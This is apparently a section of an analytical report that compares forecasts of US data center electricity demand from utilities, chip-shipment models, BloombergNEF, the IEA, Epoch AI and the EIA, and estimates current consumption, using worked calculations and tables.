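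In either case, the utilities' forecast implies that the grid will add an average of 18 GW of data center load a year, compared with a record of 10 GW. That is a stronger reason to doubt the 90 GW figure than the two benchmarks from 2025.

BloombergNEF has nevertheless moved much closer to the utilities' forecasts. In December 2025, a month after Grid Strategies published the 90 GW total, BloombergNEF's forecast implied only about 38 GW of new capacity by 2030. The revision to 71 GW isn't independent evidence for the utilities' forecasts, because the developers whose announcements led BloombergNEF to raise its forecast are often the same ones asking utilities for power.

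## Forecasts from chip and server shipments

Some forecasters project data center power demand by estimating how many chips manufacturers will sell and how much electricity those chips will need. These projections are a partly separate check on forecasts built from developers' announcements and requests, because a finished building draws little power until its owner fills it with servers.

### From chips sold to electricity used

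Smith and colleagues give a detailed public account of the method. They work through five steps:

1. They take shipment forecasts from the market research firm IDC. Shipments of AI chips, the specialized processors that train and run AI models, grow from just over 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030.
2. They decide how many of these chips end up in the United States and group them into servers, increasingly with four chips each.
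3. They subtract the servers that owners retire. In the main scenario AI servers last five years on average, so a server shipped in 2025 drops out of the count in 2030.
4. They estimate each server's average draw from its rated power (the most it can draw), how hard it works over the year, and what it draws when idle.
5. They add storage, networking equipment, cooling and losses in the building's power supply.

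Suppose manufacturers sell 1 million AI chips a year worldwide, 80% of them go to the United States, each server holds four, and servers are retired after five years. The country then adds 200,000 servers a year and has 1 million after five years. From then on, new servers only replace retired ones, so the total stops growing even though sales continue.

Suppose also that each server has a rated power of 6 kilowatts (kW), and draws 70% of that when working and 20% when idle. On Smith and colleagues' assumptions for 2030, AI servers work about 32% of the time. That figure combines model training, which takes a fifth of AI servers' power and keeps them 80% busy, with inference (answering users' requests), which keeps them 20% busy. The electricity use is then:

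- average draw per server = 32% × 4.2 kW + 68% × 1.2 kW = 2.16 kW
- all servers over a year = 1 million × 2.16 kW × 8,760 hours = 18.9 TWh
- with cooling and power losses = 18.9 TWh × 1.136 = 21.5 TWh

Smith and colleagues estimate the multiplier of 1.136 for AI data centers in 2030. The 6 kW and 70% are made up, but the average draw they give is realistic. Smith and colleagues forecast 649 TWh for 2030 and expect nearly 19 million AI servers to use 55% of it, an average of about 2.1 kW each.

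The same method can also estimate capacity. The million servers and their cooling need 6.8 GW at rated power, so their utilization is only 36%. A forecaster who started from 6.8 GW and assumed 60% utilization, roughly what BloombergNEF's figures imply, would get 36 TWh for the same chips, two thirds more than the shipment-based estimate.

### The assumptions that matter most

Smith and colleagues reran their model with different assumptions. The custom chips in the table are those that companies such as Google design for their own use.

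| Change to the main scenario | US data center consumption in 2030 |
|---|---|
| None | 649 TWh |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 TWh |
| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 TWh |
| AI servers last four years, not five | 590 TWh |
| Inference servers work harder and draw more when idle | 782 TWh |
| Every assumption at its lowest or highest value | 521 or 843 TWh |

Assumptions about how hard the servers work affect the forecast most and have the least evidence behind them. The 20% figure for idle power comes from measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and a hardware architect at a chip company agreed with it. Other industry experts thought idle power could reach 50% in commercial AI data centers, because operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. The high scenario assumes only 30%. At 50%, the server in the example would draw 57% more power on average. If that applied to every AI server,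 national consumption would exceed 843 TWh, the top of the range.

Chip counts are uncertain too. Analysts often estimate them by dividing sales revenue by an average price, and manufacturers have firm orders for only the next six months to two years. Recent forecasts of 2030 shipments are up to 50% lower than earlier ones, while revenue forecasts have risen, because buyers are moving to fewer, larger and more expensive chips. The number of chips sold is therefore a poor guide to their power use. Because power use rises with chip size, IDC partly avoids this problem by counting future high-end chips as equivalents of one Nvidia model, the B300.

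### What has happened to the December 2024 range

Berkeley Lab's December 2024 report, which is still widely quoted, projected that US data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, according to Mercom India's *US Data Center Electricity Demand Could Triple by 2028*. The lab's June 2026 update replaced that range. It projects 464 TWh in 2028 in its main scenario, close to the middle of the old range.

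The old and new forecasts give similar results for 2028, but this is weak evidence that the method is accurate, because several inputs changed a great deal and some of the changes cancel out. Smith and colleagues now use lower chip shipments but models that draw more power, and they have added custom chips, which the earlier report left out. They also cut the assumed utilization of inference servers in 2030 from 40% to 20%, after experts told them that operators size their systems for the busiest hours. In the example above, going back to 40% would raise each server's average power draw by 22%.

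### The International Energy Agency and Epoch AI

The International Energy Agency (IEA) also models data center demand from server shipments, but its US forecast is about a third lower than Berkeley Lab's. In April 2025 it projected that US data centers would use 425 TWh in 2030, 130% more than in 2024, according to Breakthrough Energy's *The U.S. and China drive data center power consumption*.

The IEA's forecast doesn't seem to have changed much since. In 2026, its *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030* forecast that US electricity demand would grow by nearly 2% a year to 2030 and that data centers would account for around half of the increase. That half is about 220 TWh. Data centers used roughly 215 TWh in 2025 if their US consumption grew as fast as the IEA's world total, so the increase would bring them to about 435 TWh in 2030.

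Its global forecast has barely changed either. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from April 2026, projects that worldwide consumption will rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030. The agency kept its forecast close to the 2025 version despite booming investment because shortages of chips, grid connections and equipment made faster growth before 2030 less likely. It sees more potential for consumption to exceed the forecast after 2030. A newer outlook, which includes IEA's *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026), appeared on 19 November 2026, so the April figures may be out of date.

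Smith and colleagues attribute the gap between the two US forecasts to different assumptions about shipments. Another likely reason is that the IEA allows for bottlenecks, while Berkeley Lab deliberately leaves out changes in the availability of grid power. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile because Berkeley Lab's 649 TWh would be 68% of the IEA's world total for 2030, while the IEA put the US share at about 45% in 2024.

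The research group Epoch AI estimates capacity with a simpler version of the method. It multiplies the number of AI chips sold by each chip's rated power, then by 2.5 to cover the rest of the server, networking, cooling and other equipment. All the chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW worldwide if they ran at full power at the same time. The 2.5 multiplier is much larger than Berkeley Lab's 1.136 because Epoch AI starts from the bare chip and Berkeley Lab from the whole server. Epoch AI based its multiplier on one Nvidia system, so it will be wrong for some other designs.

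*What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an Epoch AI guide updated in July, suggests that US AI data centers could demand 100 GW by the end of the decade if current trends continue. This is about twice the figure from a year earlier, when Epoch AI's joint report with EPRI estimated that US AI demand could grow from 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, according to RTO Insider's *EPRI, Epoch AI Estimate Power Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

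The 100 GW figure is an extrapolation, but it is unclear which trend it continues. Ostrovsky says data center power requirements are roughly doubling every year. If half of the 30 GW of chips, or 15 GW, were in the United States at the end of 2025, doubling every year for five years would give 480 GW. Growth of 46% a year would reach 100 GW over the same period.

| Forecast | Published | What it covers | Result |
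|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | April 2025 | All US data centers, annual consumption | 425 TWh in 2030 |
| Berkeley Lab | June 2026 | All US data centers except crypto mines, annual consumption | 649 TWh in 2030 |
| Epoch AI | July 2026 | US AI data centers only, power demand | 100 GW by the end of the decade |
| BloombergNEF's AI-chip scenario | July 2026 | US share of capacity added for AI servers | 207 GW from 2023 to 2033 |

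Epoch AI's figure is compatible with Berkeley Lab's. AI servers and their cooling use about 405 TWh in Berkeley Lab's main scenario for 2030, and 100 GW of AI data centers would use that much at 46% utilization. Epoch AI's figure is harder to reconcile with BloombergNEF's base case, in which all US data centers, including those not used for AI, total 118 GW in 2030.

### BloombergNEF's AI-chip scenario

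BloombergNEF's July 2026 report includes a second scenario, based on the AI chip sales outlook of Bloomberg Intelligence, another research arm of Bloomberg. If chip sales were the only limit on construction, companies could add as much as 325 GW of data center capacity worldwide between 2023 and 2033, and BloombergNEF expects 207 GW of that to go to the United States. The scenario exceeds the base case by 42 GW in 2030 and 63 GW in 2033.

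Utility Dive reported the 207 GW as total US data center demand by 2033, but BloombergNEF's own summary describes it as capacity added since 2023. The size of the gap between the 207 GW and BloombergNEF's base case shows which description is right. BloombergNEF hasn't published a base case figure for 2033, but steady growth from 118 GW in 2030 to 194 GW in 2035 would put it at about 164 GW.

If 207 GW were the total, the gap in 2033 would be about 43 GW. A 63 GW gap would require a base case of 144 GW in 2033. The base case would then have to grow by less than 9 GW a year from 2030 to 2033 and by 25 GW a year for the last two years, a jump that nothing in the summary suggests.

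The 207 GW is almost certainly added capacity, not total capacity. On that reading, the base case adds 144 GW over the same period, and the country had about 20 GW at the start of 2023. That starting figure is plausible, since Kou and Limandibhratha put US capacity at almost 35 GW in 2024. Total capacity in 2033 would then be about 227 GW, so comparing 207 GW with the base case's 194 GW for 2035 makes the two scenarios look much closer than they are.

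BloombergNEF lists four developments that could close the gap, three of which would reduce the capacity the chips need:

- Owners could replace chips sooner, so that more of the new ones go into existing buildings. Smith and colleagues found reports of AI chips lasting only one to three years, but also reports that Google still fully uses some that are eight years old.
- More of the chips could go abroad. The scenario sends 64% of the new capacity to the United States, and the gap would disappear at 44%.
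- Companies could buy fewer chips. US purchases would have to be 30% lower over the whole period, or about a third lower from 2026 on if chips sold earlier needed the 30 GW that Epoch AI estimates.
- Developers could build data centers and power supplies at unprecedented rates. US capacity would have to grow by about 22 GW a year from the end of 2025 to 2033, compared with 15 GW a year in the base case.

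A different US share could close most of the gap without any change in chip sales. Bank of America assumes that only half of AI computing load will be in North America. If the US share of BloombergNEF's 325 GW were also half, the gap would shrink from 63 GW to about 19 GW.

Faster construction looks much less likely to close the gap. Going from 47 GW to 227 GW in eight years means adding 180 GW. At its record rate of 10 GW a year, the grid would connect 80 GW of that, and the other 100 GW would need on-site power. BloombergNEF doesn't think developers have announced enough credible on-site gas capacity to reach 227 GW unless the grid connects data centers much faster. There are another 50 GW of speculative projects, but they have no timeline.

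The shortage looks worse given the IEA's finding that reliable on-site gas supply takes 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the demand it serves. 100 GW of data centers could therefore need most or all of the 124 GW of plants that BloombergNEF counted in July. The IEA expects on-site gas to power only 15 to 27 GW of data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States.

BloombergNEF says the real shortfall is larger than 63 GW because the scenario covers only AI servers, while the 144 GW in the base case also includes data centers for ordinary computing. The firm expects AI to take up more than half of US capacity. If the share were 60% in 2033, the base case would include about 98 GW for AI and the shortfall would be about 109 GW. That shortfall estimate is probably too high, because BloombergNEF counts leased data centers as a separate category, and many of them may also hold AI chips.

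### What shipments can and cannot show

Chip supply limits how much power AI computing can draw. London Economics International used this limit to test other forecasts in July 2025 and found that meeting US data center load projections for 2030 would require 90% of the world's chips. It called this "unrealistic", Utility Dive reported.

The limit is tightest in the next year or two. IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* cites an estimate that production of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, can support at most about 25 GW of new AI servers a year worldwide through 2027. With a US share of 64% and a multiplier of 1.136 for cooling, that is about 18 GW of US data center capacity a year. BloombergNEF's base case needs 14 GW a year up to 2030. This is consistent with the firm's finding, reported by Latitude Media, that more than enough chip manufacturing is under way.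 The AI-chip scenario needs about 23 GW a year on average, so most of its growth would have to come after the memory shortage eases.

Shipment data are much weaker on where the chips go. IDC has only a global figure for custom AI chips and uses it as the US figure, although Google, for example, also rents out its chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan. Smith and colleagues had no data to correct this, and their scenario with 15% fewer chips is partly meant to allow for it. Shipment data also can't show which state or utility will have to supply the power, or whether a site will have power when the chips arrive.

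A chip-based forecast can be the ceiling in BloombergNEF's report but lower than utilities' forecasts elsewhere because BloombergNEF compares chip sales with a base case that it has already reduced for failed projects and limited energy supply. Utilities' forecasts still include some duplicate and speculative projects, for which nobody will buy chips. For example, *Increasing the Certainty and Transparency of Load Forecasts* (Wilson, 2026) compares utilities' forecast of 90 GW of data center growth by 2030 with about 65 GW based on chip shipments.

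BloombergNEF's AI-chip scenario also falls between the other two forecasts when all three are in the same units. It adds about 113 GW of installed capacity between 2025 and 2030, compared with 71 GW in the base case. Utilities forecast 90 GW, which equals about 129 GW of installed capacity if the 90 GW is peak load and peak load is 70% of capacity. If the 90 GW is already installed capacity, the chip scenario is the highest of the three.

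Publication dates also matter, since the 65 GW estimate is from May 2024. Bank of America's newer chip-based estimate is an increase of 125 GW, compared with BloombergNEF's 113 GW, but the bank assumed a smaller share for North America than BloombergNEF did for the United States alone. With BloombergNEF's 64% share, the bank's estimate would be 159 GW. The reliability of an upper limit derived from chip sales therefore depends on the sales outlook and the assumed US share.

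## The Energy Information Administration's projections

The EIA publishes two outlooks. The monthly Short-Term Energy Outlook forecasts up to two years ahead. The Annual Energy Outlook runs to 2050 and consists of cases, each a projection of what could happen under a given set of assumptions.

The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026*, released on 8 April 2026, contains 11 cases, which the agency says are "not predictions of what will happen". The EIA renamed the main case, formerly the Reference case, the Counterfactual Baseline because people often took it for the agency's preferred or most likely case. The method hasn't changed. The case assumes that the laws of December 2025 stay in force until 2050, and it is the baseline against which the other ten are compared.

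A gap between BloombergNEF's base case and the EIA's baseline is therefore not a disagreement between two forecasts. The EIA's cases still show which scenarios it considers worth modeling, and its highest data center case is a natural comparison for BloombergNEF's 20%.

### How the annual model treats data centers

According to the EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), the model projects the floor area of 11 types of commercial building in each of nine regions, then multiplies it by the energy needed per square foot for each service, such as lighting, heating, cooling and servers. The model spreads servers across most building types because many offices, hospitals and universities have server rooms. It counts standalone data centers as "other" buildings, a category that accounts for 581 of the 818 TWh that servers use in 2050 in the highest case.

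Commercial floor area grows by only 0.8% to 1.2% a year, so nearly all the growth in servers' electricity use must come from more electricity per square foot. The EIA estimates that increase from the number of servers and the power each one draws. It takes its historical figures from Berkeley Lab's December 2024 report and uses a 2018 survey of commercial buildings to determine where the servers are.

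Two of the 11 cases matter most for data centers.

| | Counterfactual Baseline | High Electricity Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the number of AI servers | Exponential to 2040, then linear | Exponential to 2050 |
| Servers of all kinds in 2050 | 60 million | 113 million |
| AI servers' share of them | about 30% | about 60% |
| Average power draw of AI servers in 2050 | Set by the baseline | 40% above the baseline |
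| Extra efficiency gains | 10% less power every three years after 2040 | None |
| Server electricity use in 2050 | 446 TWh | 818 TWh |

After 2040, the efficiency gains lower average power draw by 10% every three years, or about 30% over a decade. Without them, the baseline would reach roughly 630 TWh in 2050, about halfway to the high case. The gains begin too late to affect any comparison for 2035.

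The server figures leave out cooling, as well as storage and networking equipment. The EIA estimates that cooling uses 84 TWh more electricity in the high case than in the baseline in 2050.

The EIA's case descriptions also list server consumption in 2050 as 800 TWh in the baseline and 1,440 TWh in the high case, both about 1.8 times the published results of 446 and 818 TWh. The EIA labels the larger numbers as modeling parameters but doesn't explain the difference there. The larger numbers are also odd, because dividing them by the number of servers gives an average draw of about 1.5 kW in both cases, even though the high case has twice the share of AI servers and each of those draws 40% more. The comparisons below use the published results.

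### Server use in 2030 and 2035

The EIA's written reports give server totals only for 2050. The estimates here are calculated from the start and end points, so the year-by-year results for each case in the agency's separate data tables take precedence over them.

Servers used about 7% of commercial electricity in 2025, according to the EIA. Its September 2026 figures for sales growth imply that the commercial sector bought about 1,500 TWh in 2025, so servers used about 105 TWh. In the table, the lower figure in each range assumes growth by the same percentage every year, and the higher figure assumes growth by the same number of terawatt-hours every year.

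| Servers only | 2025 | 2030 (derived) | 2035 (derived) | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Baseline | 105 TWh | 140–170 TWh | 190–240 TWh | 446 TWh |
| High Electricity Demand | 105 TWh | 160–250 TWh | 240–390 TWh | 818 TWh |

The high case should reach at most about 390 TWh in 2035, because growth that speeds up over time stays below a straight line between the same endpoints. The baseline could be somewhat above its range in 2035, since its growth slows after 2040, but it is unlikely to exceed the high case.

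### 20% in 2035 and 818 TWh in 2050

BloombergNEF's 20% share in 2035 is equivalent to roughly 1,000 to 1,140 TWh. Applying the same share to the EIA's projections gives a similar figure, 920 to 980 TWh. The EIA projects that US electricity consumption will grow by 0.9% to 1.6% a year, depending on the case, which would bring it from 4,195 TWh in 2025 to between 4,590 and 4,920 TWh in 2035.

All of these figures are above 818 TWh, the most that servers use in any EIA case, and BloombergNEF expects data centers to reach that level 15 years sooner. Part of the gap arises because BloombergNEF's share covers whole data centers, while the 818 TWh covers only the servers in them.

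Cooling alone accounts for nearly all of the gap with the 2050 figure. In the high case, servers use 372 TWh more than in the baseline and cooling uses 84 TWh more, or about 23 TWh of extra cooling for every 100 TWh of extra server use. At that ratio, cooling servers that use 818 TWh would take another 185 TWh, for a total of about 1,000 TWh. The ratio may be too high, because the EIA also assumes that cooling is more intensive in the high case.

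Counting storage, networking and everything else besides servers puts the EIA's most aggressive case, the high case, above BloombergNEF's 2035 forecast by 2050. If servers use 60% of a data center's electricity, as the International Energy Agency estimates, whole data centers would use about 1,360 TWh in 2050 in the high case, or about 22% of US consumption at that case's growth rate. With steady growth, they would pass 1,000 TWh around 2046, about 11 years after BloombergNEF expects them to reach that level.

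### Where the 2035 gap comes from

The table breaks down the 2035 gap by starting from BloombergNEF's figure and changing one thing at a time to reach the EIA's. It assumes steady percentage growth in the EIA's cases. BloombergNEF's shares imply that US data centers used about 248 TWh in 2025. At the same 60% share, servers would account for about 149 TWh of that.

| Electricity use in 2035 (derived) | Compared with the baseline | Compared with the high case |
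|---|---|---|
| BloombergNEF, whole data centers | 1,000 TWh | 1,000 TWh |
| BloombergNEF, servers only | 600 TWh | 600 TWh |
| BloombergNEF's 2025 level with the EIA's growth rate | 265 TWh | 340 TWh |
| The EIA's 2025 level and growth rate | 190 TWh | 240 TWh |

About half of the gap, or 400 TWh, comes from counting only servers. Cooling would account for about 135 TWh of that at the EIA's ratio, and other equipment and losses make up the rest. Slower growth explains another 260 to 335 TWh, and the lower starting level explains the remaining 75 to 100 TWh.

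The split between growth and starting level depends on the assumed path. If the high case followed a straight line to 2050, slower growth would explain only about 50 TWh and the starting level about 160 TWh. But the EIA describes the growth as exponential, so the figures in the table are probably more accurate for the high case.

The outlook's economic projections date from August 2025, but their age matters little because they affect servers mainly through floor area. Moving from the slowest to the fastest growth in floor area would raise servers' electricity use by about 4% by 2035.

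The cut-off for laws doesn't explain the gap either. The policies that the EIA varies between cases cover emissions from power plants and vehicles, so they mostly affect how the country generates electricity and how many electric cars it has to charge. The main developments for data centers since December 2025 have been restrictions, such as New York's moratorium and the Texas audit. Including them would lower the projections and widen the gap.

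The server data are older than the rest, but newer data would not raise the starting point. Smith and colleagues have since estimated that 2024 consumption was at the low end of the December 2024 report's range, mainly because manufacturers had shipped fewer AI chips than that report assumed.

That older Berkeley Lab report also projected much faster growth than the EIA did. It projected that data centers would use 325 to 580 TWh in 2028, including about 195 to 350 TWh for servers. Even with straight-line growth, the EIA's high case would reach only about 190 TWh that year. The EIA used Berkeley Lab's historical data but chose not to use its projections, so outdated data doesn't explain the EIA's slower growth.

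AI servers grow slowly in the baseline, reaching about 18 million in 2050 (30% of 60 million servers). Berkeley Lab expects nearly 19 million in 2030. The two organizations may define AI servers somewhat differently, but that is unlikely to explain a 20-year gap.

The EIA also projects slower growth than its own estimates imply for recent years. It notes that 818 TWh is more than 16 times what servers used in 2020, so they used no more than 51 TWh that year. Server use therefore at least doubled by 2025, growing by about 15% a year. From 2025 to 2050, it grows by an average of 6% a year in the baseline and less than 9% in the high case. If it kept growing by 15% a year, it would reach about 445 TWh in 2035, a level the baseline doesn't reach until 2050.

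### The forecast for 2026 and 2027

The latest edition of the EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), from 10 November, forecasts that power plants will generate almost 4,390 TWh in 2026, 2.7% more than in 2025, and that generation will grow another 1.2% in 2027. The agency attributes the 2026 growth to commercial demand and a hot summer. It expects a milder summer in 2027, which would lower household electricity use.

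The EIA's forecast changed considerably over the year. In January, the EIA forecast growth of 1.1% in 2026 and 2.6% in 2027. The May and June growth rates can be calculated from the totals in Reuters' *US power use to beat record highs in 2026 and 2027* (2026) and in the Reuters story on the next edition. The July rates can be calculated from SEJ's *US Power Use To Beat Record Highs In 2026 And 2027*, and Enerdata's *US electricity consumption is expected to rise by 2%/year* (2026) gives the October rates.

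| Edition (2026) | What grows | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Generation by the power sector | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| February | Load on the grid | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| May | Consumption | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| June | Consumption | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| July | Consumption | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| September | Sales to customers | almost 2% | nearly 2% |
| October | Consumption | 2.2% | 1.6% |
| November | Generation by the power sector | 2.7% | 1.2% |

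The measures differ slightly, so small changes from one row to the next mean little. The January and November editions use the same measure. Between those editions, the forecast for 2026 rose by about 80 TWh, but the forecast for 2027 rose by only about 20 TWh, to roughly 4,440 TWh. Most of the revision therefore moved growth from 2027 to 2026.

The forecast includes data centers in the commercial sector and doesn't show them separately. Growth in that sector followed the same pattern. In January the EIA expected commercial demand to rise by 2.4% in 2026 and 4.3% in 2027, RTO Insider reported. By October the agency had changed these figures to 3.7% and 2.8%, which lowered the forecast growth over the two years combined from 6.8% to 6.6%.

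Texas accounts for part of the lower growth in 2027. In September, after the state stopped connecting new data centers to the grid, the EIA cut its 2027 sales forecast for Texas and three neighboring states from 829 to 790 TWh. The region's forecast growth that year fell from 64 to 29 TWh, still nearly 40% of the national increase. The EIA made the cut within weeks of the governor's order, sooner than an annual outlook could have reflected it.

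The short-term forecast is a better check on BloombergNEF than the 2050 cases, because it is an actual forecast and can soon be tested. The October growth rates add about 100 TWh of commercial demand over two years. BloombergNEF expects data center capacity to grow by about 14 GW a year up to 2030. At 60% utilization, two years of that growth would add about 150 TWh, about 50% more than the EIA expects from all commercial customers, including data centers.

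Both forecasts could still be right. If capacity grew by a steady 20% a year instead, data centers would add about 110 TWh by the end of 2027 and much more later in the decade. New sites also take time to fill, and electricity from a data center's own gas turbines doesn't appear in a utility's sales. But if sales keep rising only as fast as the EIA expects, growth would have to speed up considerably after 2027 to reach BloombergNEF's forecast for 2030.

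### The higher-demand test

The EIA has also tested what would happen if demand grew faster than its short-term forecast. The EIA's *Fossil generation could rise with faster-than-expected growth in data center power demand* (2026), published on 12 March, raised the February forecast's growth rates for 2026 and 2027 by half in regions with a lot of data center construction, from 10% to about 15% a year in ERCOT and from 3% to about 4.5% in PJM. It added one percentage point everywhere else.

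The Energy Information Administration left the number of power plants unchanged in its projections because developers can't plan, build and connect many more within two years. Existing gas and coal plants had to run more instead.

| | February forecast | Higher-demand test |
|---|---|---|
| Change in gas-fired generation, 2025 to 2027 | +29 TWh | +123 TWh |
| Change in coal-fired generation, 2025 to 2027 | −68 TWh | −37 TWh |
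| Increase in the 2027 wholesale price in ERCOT | — | $37 per MWh (79%) |
| Average increase at the other main trading hubs | — | $2.10 per MWh |

The additional gas and coal generation comes to 125 TWh in 2027, enough for about 24 GW of data centers at 60% utilization. Most of the country could provide it at little cost, but Texas could not because its grid has few connections to its neighbors. In late summer, when demand peaks and the wind is weak, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, would have to run its most expensive plants.

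The test covers two years and does not show whether the grid could support 194 GW in 2035. Its results suggest that a shortage of generation would occur first in Texas. The near-term risk there has since fallen because the EIA now expects less growth in the region than it did in the summer.

The EIA's February forecast used the latest projections by PJM and ERCOT, so it depends partly on the requests that data center developers submit to utilities. However, the EIA combines those projections with its own estimates of economic activity and weather.

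### Caution or delay

It is reasonable for a 25-year projection to assume that growth slows. If servers' electricity use kept growing by 15% a year until 2050, they would need about 3,900 TWh in that year, nearly as much as the whole country uses now. Something would stop that growth, but nobody knows when. The EIA assumes a slowdown from 2040 in its baseline and none in its high case, which is a reasonable way to show how much this assumption affects projected demand.

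Past experience also favors caution. Total US electricity use barely grew between 2005 and 2019, although people and companies used far more computing by the end of that period. BIC Magazine's *Electricity use for commercial computing could surpass space cooling, ventilation* reports that more efficient equipment slowed the growth in computers' electricity use. The EIA expected demand for computing to outpace efficiency gains from now on, but a model that left out those gains would have badly overestimated computers' electricity use in the past.

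Analysts also use the baseline, unlike a forecast, to measure the effect of a policy or a fuel price by changing one assumption and comparing the results. For that purpose, stable assumptions matter more than including the latest announced projects, many of which developers will never build.

None of this justifies the growth rate projected for the first ten years. Growth could be fast before a slowdown in 2040, and the EIA itself assumes exponential growth until then. But the rate it assumes is much lower than in both its own estimates for 2020 to 2025 and the forecast by Berkeley Lab, which supplied the EIA's server data.

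The cases for total electricity have the same problem. Consumption grew by 2.1% a year over the last five years, and the short-term forecast shows growth of about 2% a year through 2027. In the fastest of the annual outlook's 11 cases, growth averages 1.6% a year over 25 years. That average could include a fast start, so it doesn't contradict the short-term forecast, but none of the cases has recent growth continuing for the full 25 years. The EIA says it is working on model runs with a wider range of economic growth and a closer link between energy use and the economy.

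The agency's projections have been moving toward the higher forecasts. An earlier outlook projected that all commercial computing, including desktop computers, would rise from 8% of the commercial sector's electricity use in 2024 to 20% in 2050. In the 2026 edition, servers alone reach 22% to 33%. Synapse Energy's *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy* attributes much of the increase in projected demand growth between the last two editions to data center servers. The EIA now describes data centers as "emerging as the dominant driver" of long-term growth in electricity use.

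On balance, the high case is more useful than the baseline for judging BloombergNEF's forecast, mainly as a low estimate. The baseline's 446 TWh for 2050 is hard to defend as an expectation when Berkeley Lab projects that AI servers alone will use about 357 TWh in 2030. The next annual outlook is due in 2027. If the EIA replaces its server data with Berkeley Lab's June 2026 figures but keeps its own growth rates, the starting level will hardly change and most of the gap with BloombergNEF's forecast will remain.

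## Current electricity use and the record of past forecasts

Forecasters disagree about how much electricity US data centers already use. Their figures for 2025 are equivalent to between 105 and 366 TWh. The table converts shares of national electricity to TWh using the EIA's total of 4,195 TWh for that year.

| Source | Published figure | Annual consumption in 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
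| EIA | 7% of commercial electricity | about 105 TWh (derived) | Servers only |
| EPRI | 4–5% of US electricity "today" | 170–210 TWh (derived) | Whole sites, including crypto mines |
| Berkeley Lab | 192 TWh in 2024 | about 240 TWh (derived) | Whole sites, excluding crypto mines |
| BloombergNEF | 47 GW installed at the end of 2025; 5.9% of US electricity | about 248 TWh (derived) | Whole sites |
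| 451 Research | 64.4 GW of grid power; 366 TWh | 366 TWh | Hyperscale, leased and crypto-mining sites |

The three estimates in the middle are closer than they look, because EPRI's is probably a year older. *Powering Intelligence 2026* (Wilson, Blanford and colleagues, 2026) puts the share at 4% to 5%, which matches EPRI's estimate of 177 to 192 TWh for 2024. Berkeley Lab projects that consumption will grow by about 25% a year from 2024 to 2028. At that rate, EPRI's range would be 220 to 240 TWh in 2025, just below BloombergNEF's 248 TWh.

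The EIA figure is low mainly because it covers only servers. If servers use 60% of a site's electricity, 105 TWh of server use implies about 175 TWh for whole data centers. That is still well below the middle estimates and nearly equal to Berkeley Lab's estimate of 176 TWh for 2023 (Smith, 2025, *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*). The EIA took its historical server data from that work, so its figure may miss most of the growth since 2023.

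Differences in scope don't explain why 451 Research's figure is so high. Its 366 TWh, which S&P Global published as a forecast for 2025, is 118 TWh more than BloombergNEF's share implies. Crypto mines can't account for much of the gap. All the data centers on the ERCOT grid, where mines are common, used only 25 TWh in 2025, including the mines. EPRI counts mines too, and its total is much lower. 451 Research also seems to leave out the data centers that ordinary companies run for themselves, which should make its figure lower than the others.

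A more likely reason is that 451 Research assumes data centers use more of their capacity. Its 366 TWh would be 65% of what 64.4 GW of capacity could use in a year, although the two numbers come from different editions. At the 50% that Berkeley Lab assumes for interconnection capacity, 64.4 GW would use about 280 TWh.

A study led by Harvard researchers estimated that 403 hyperscale data centers used 82 TWh in the 12 months from May 2024, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers Used 1.8% of Electricity in 2024-25* (2026). BloombergNEF's growth figures imply that hyperscalers have about 40% of US capacity. If they also use 40% of the electricity, the national total would be about 205 TWh, close to Berkeley Lab's 192 TWh for 2024. This is only a rough check, because the study may define hyperscale sites differently from BloombergNEF.

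Estimates for earlier years are also uncertain. Smith and colleagues say several organizations' estimates for 2023 broadly agree, at about 150 to 200 TWh, but the top of that range is a third higher than the bottom. In June 2026, Smith and colleagues also slightly lowered Berkeley Lab's own past estimates.

### A federal survey of data centers

On 27 November 2026 the EIA proposed an annual survey, Form EIA-872, of every US data center designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The agency expects about 1,400 responses a year. It says in the proposal that no existing source comprehensively measures the energy data centers use.

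The EIA has been testing ways to measure data centers' electricity use since March 2026, when it launched voluntary pilot studies in Texas, in Washington state, and in Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies with data centers in those places and planned to ask each about at least one site (EIA, 2026). In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the EIA administrator called the pilots a necessary step toward a mandatory national survey and promised a second round in at least three more states. The pilots also ask about on-site generation, which a utility's sales figures would not include.

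The survey won't settle the disagreement about 2025, because the EIA intends to run it in 2027 and the first national results would be for 2026. The public can comment on the proposal until 26 January 2027. The EIA doesn't say in the proposal whether companies would have to respond. If many don't, the EIA will still have to estimate part of the total.

Utilities may provide a second source of data. According to *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, Congress passed a bill on 1 December 2026 that requires the EIA to add computing sites to Form EIA-861, the annual report that utilities file. With both forms, the EIA could compare the electricity use that data centers report with the sales to them that utilities report.

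### Forecasts for 2025

BloombergNEF's and 451 Research's forecasts for 2025 were both too low. BloombergNEF found that installed capacity at the end of the year was 16% above its forecast, which implies a forecast of about 40.5 GW. Utility Dive reported that nearly every region had more capacity than the firm expected. The largest difference was in Texas, which had 8.9 GW, 20% more than the forecast of 7.4 GW. Texas accounted for only 1.5 GW of the 6.5 GW national error, and capacity in the rest of the country was about 15% above forecast.

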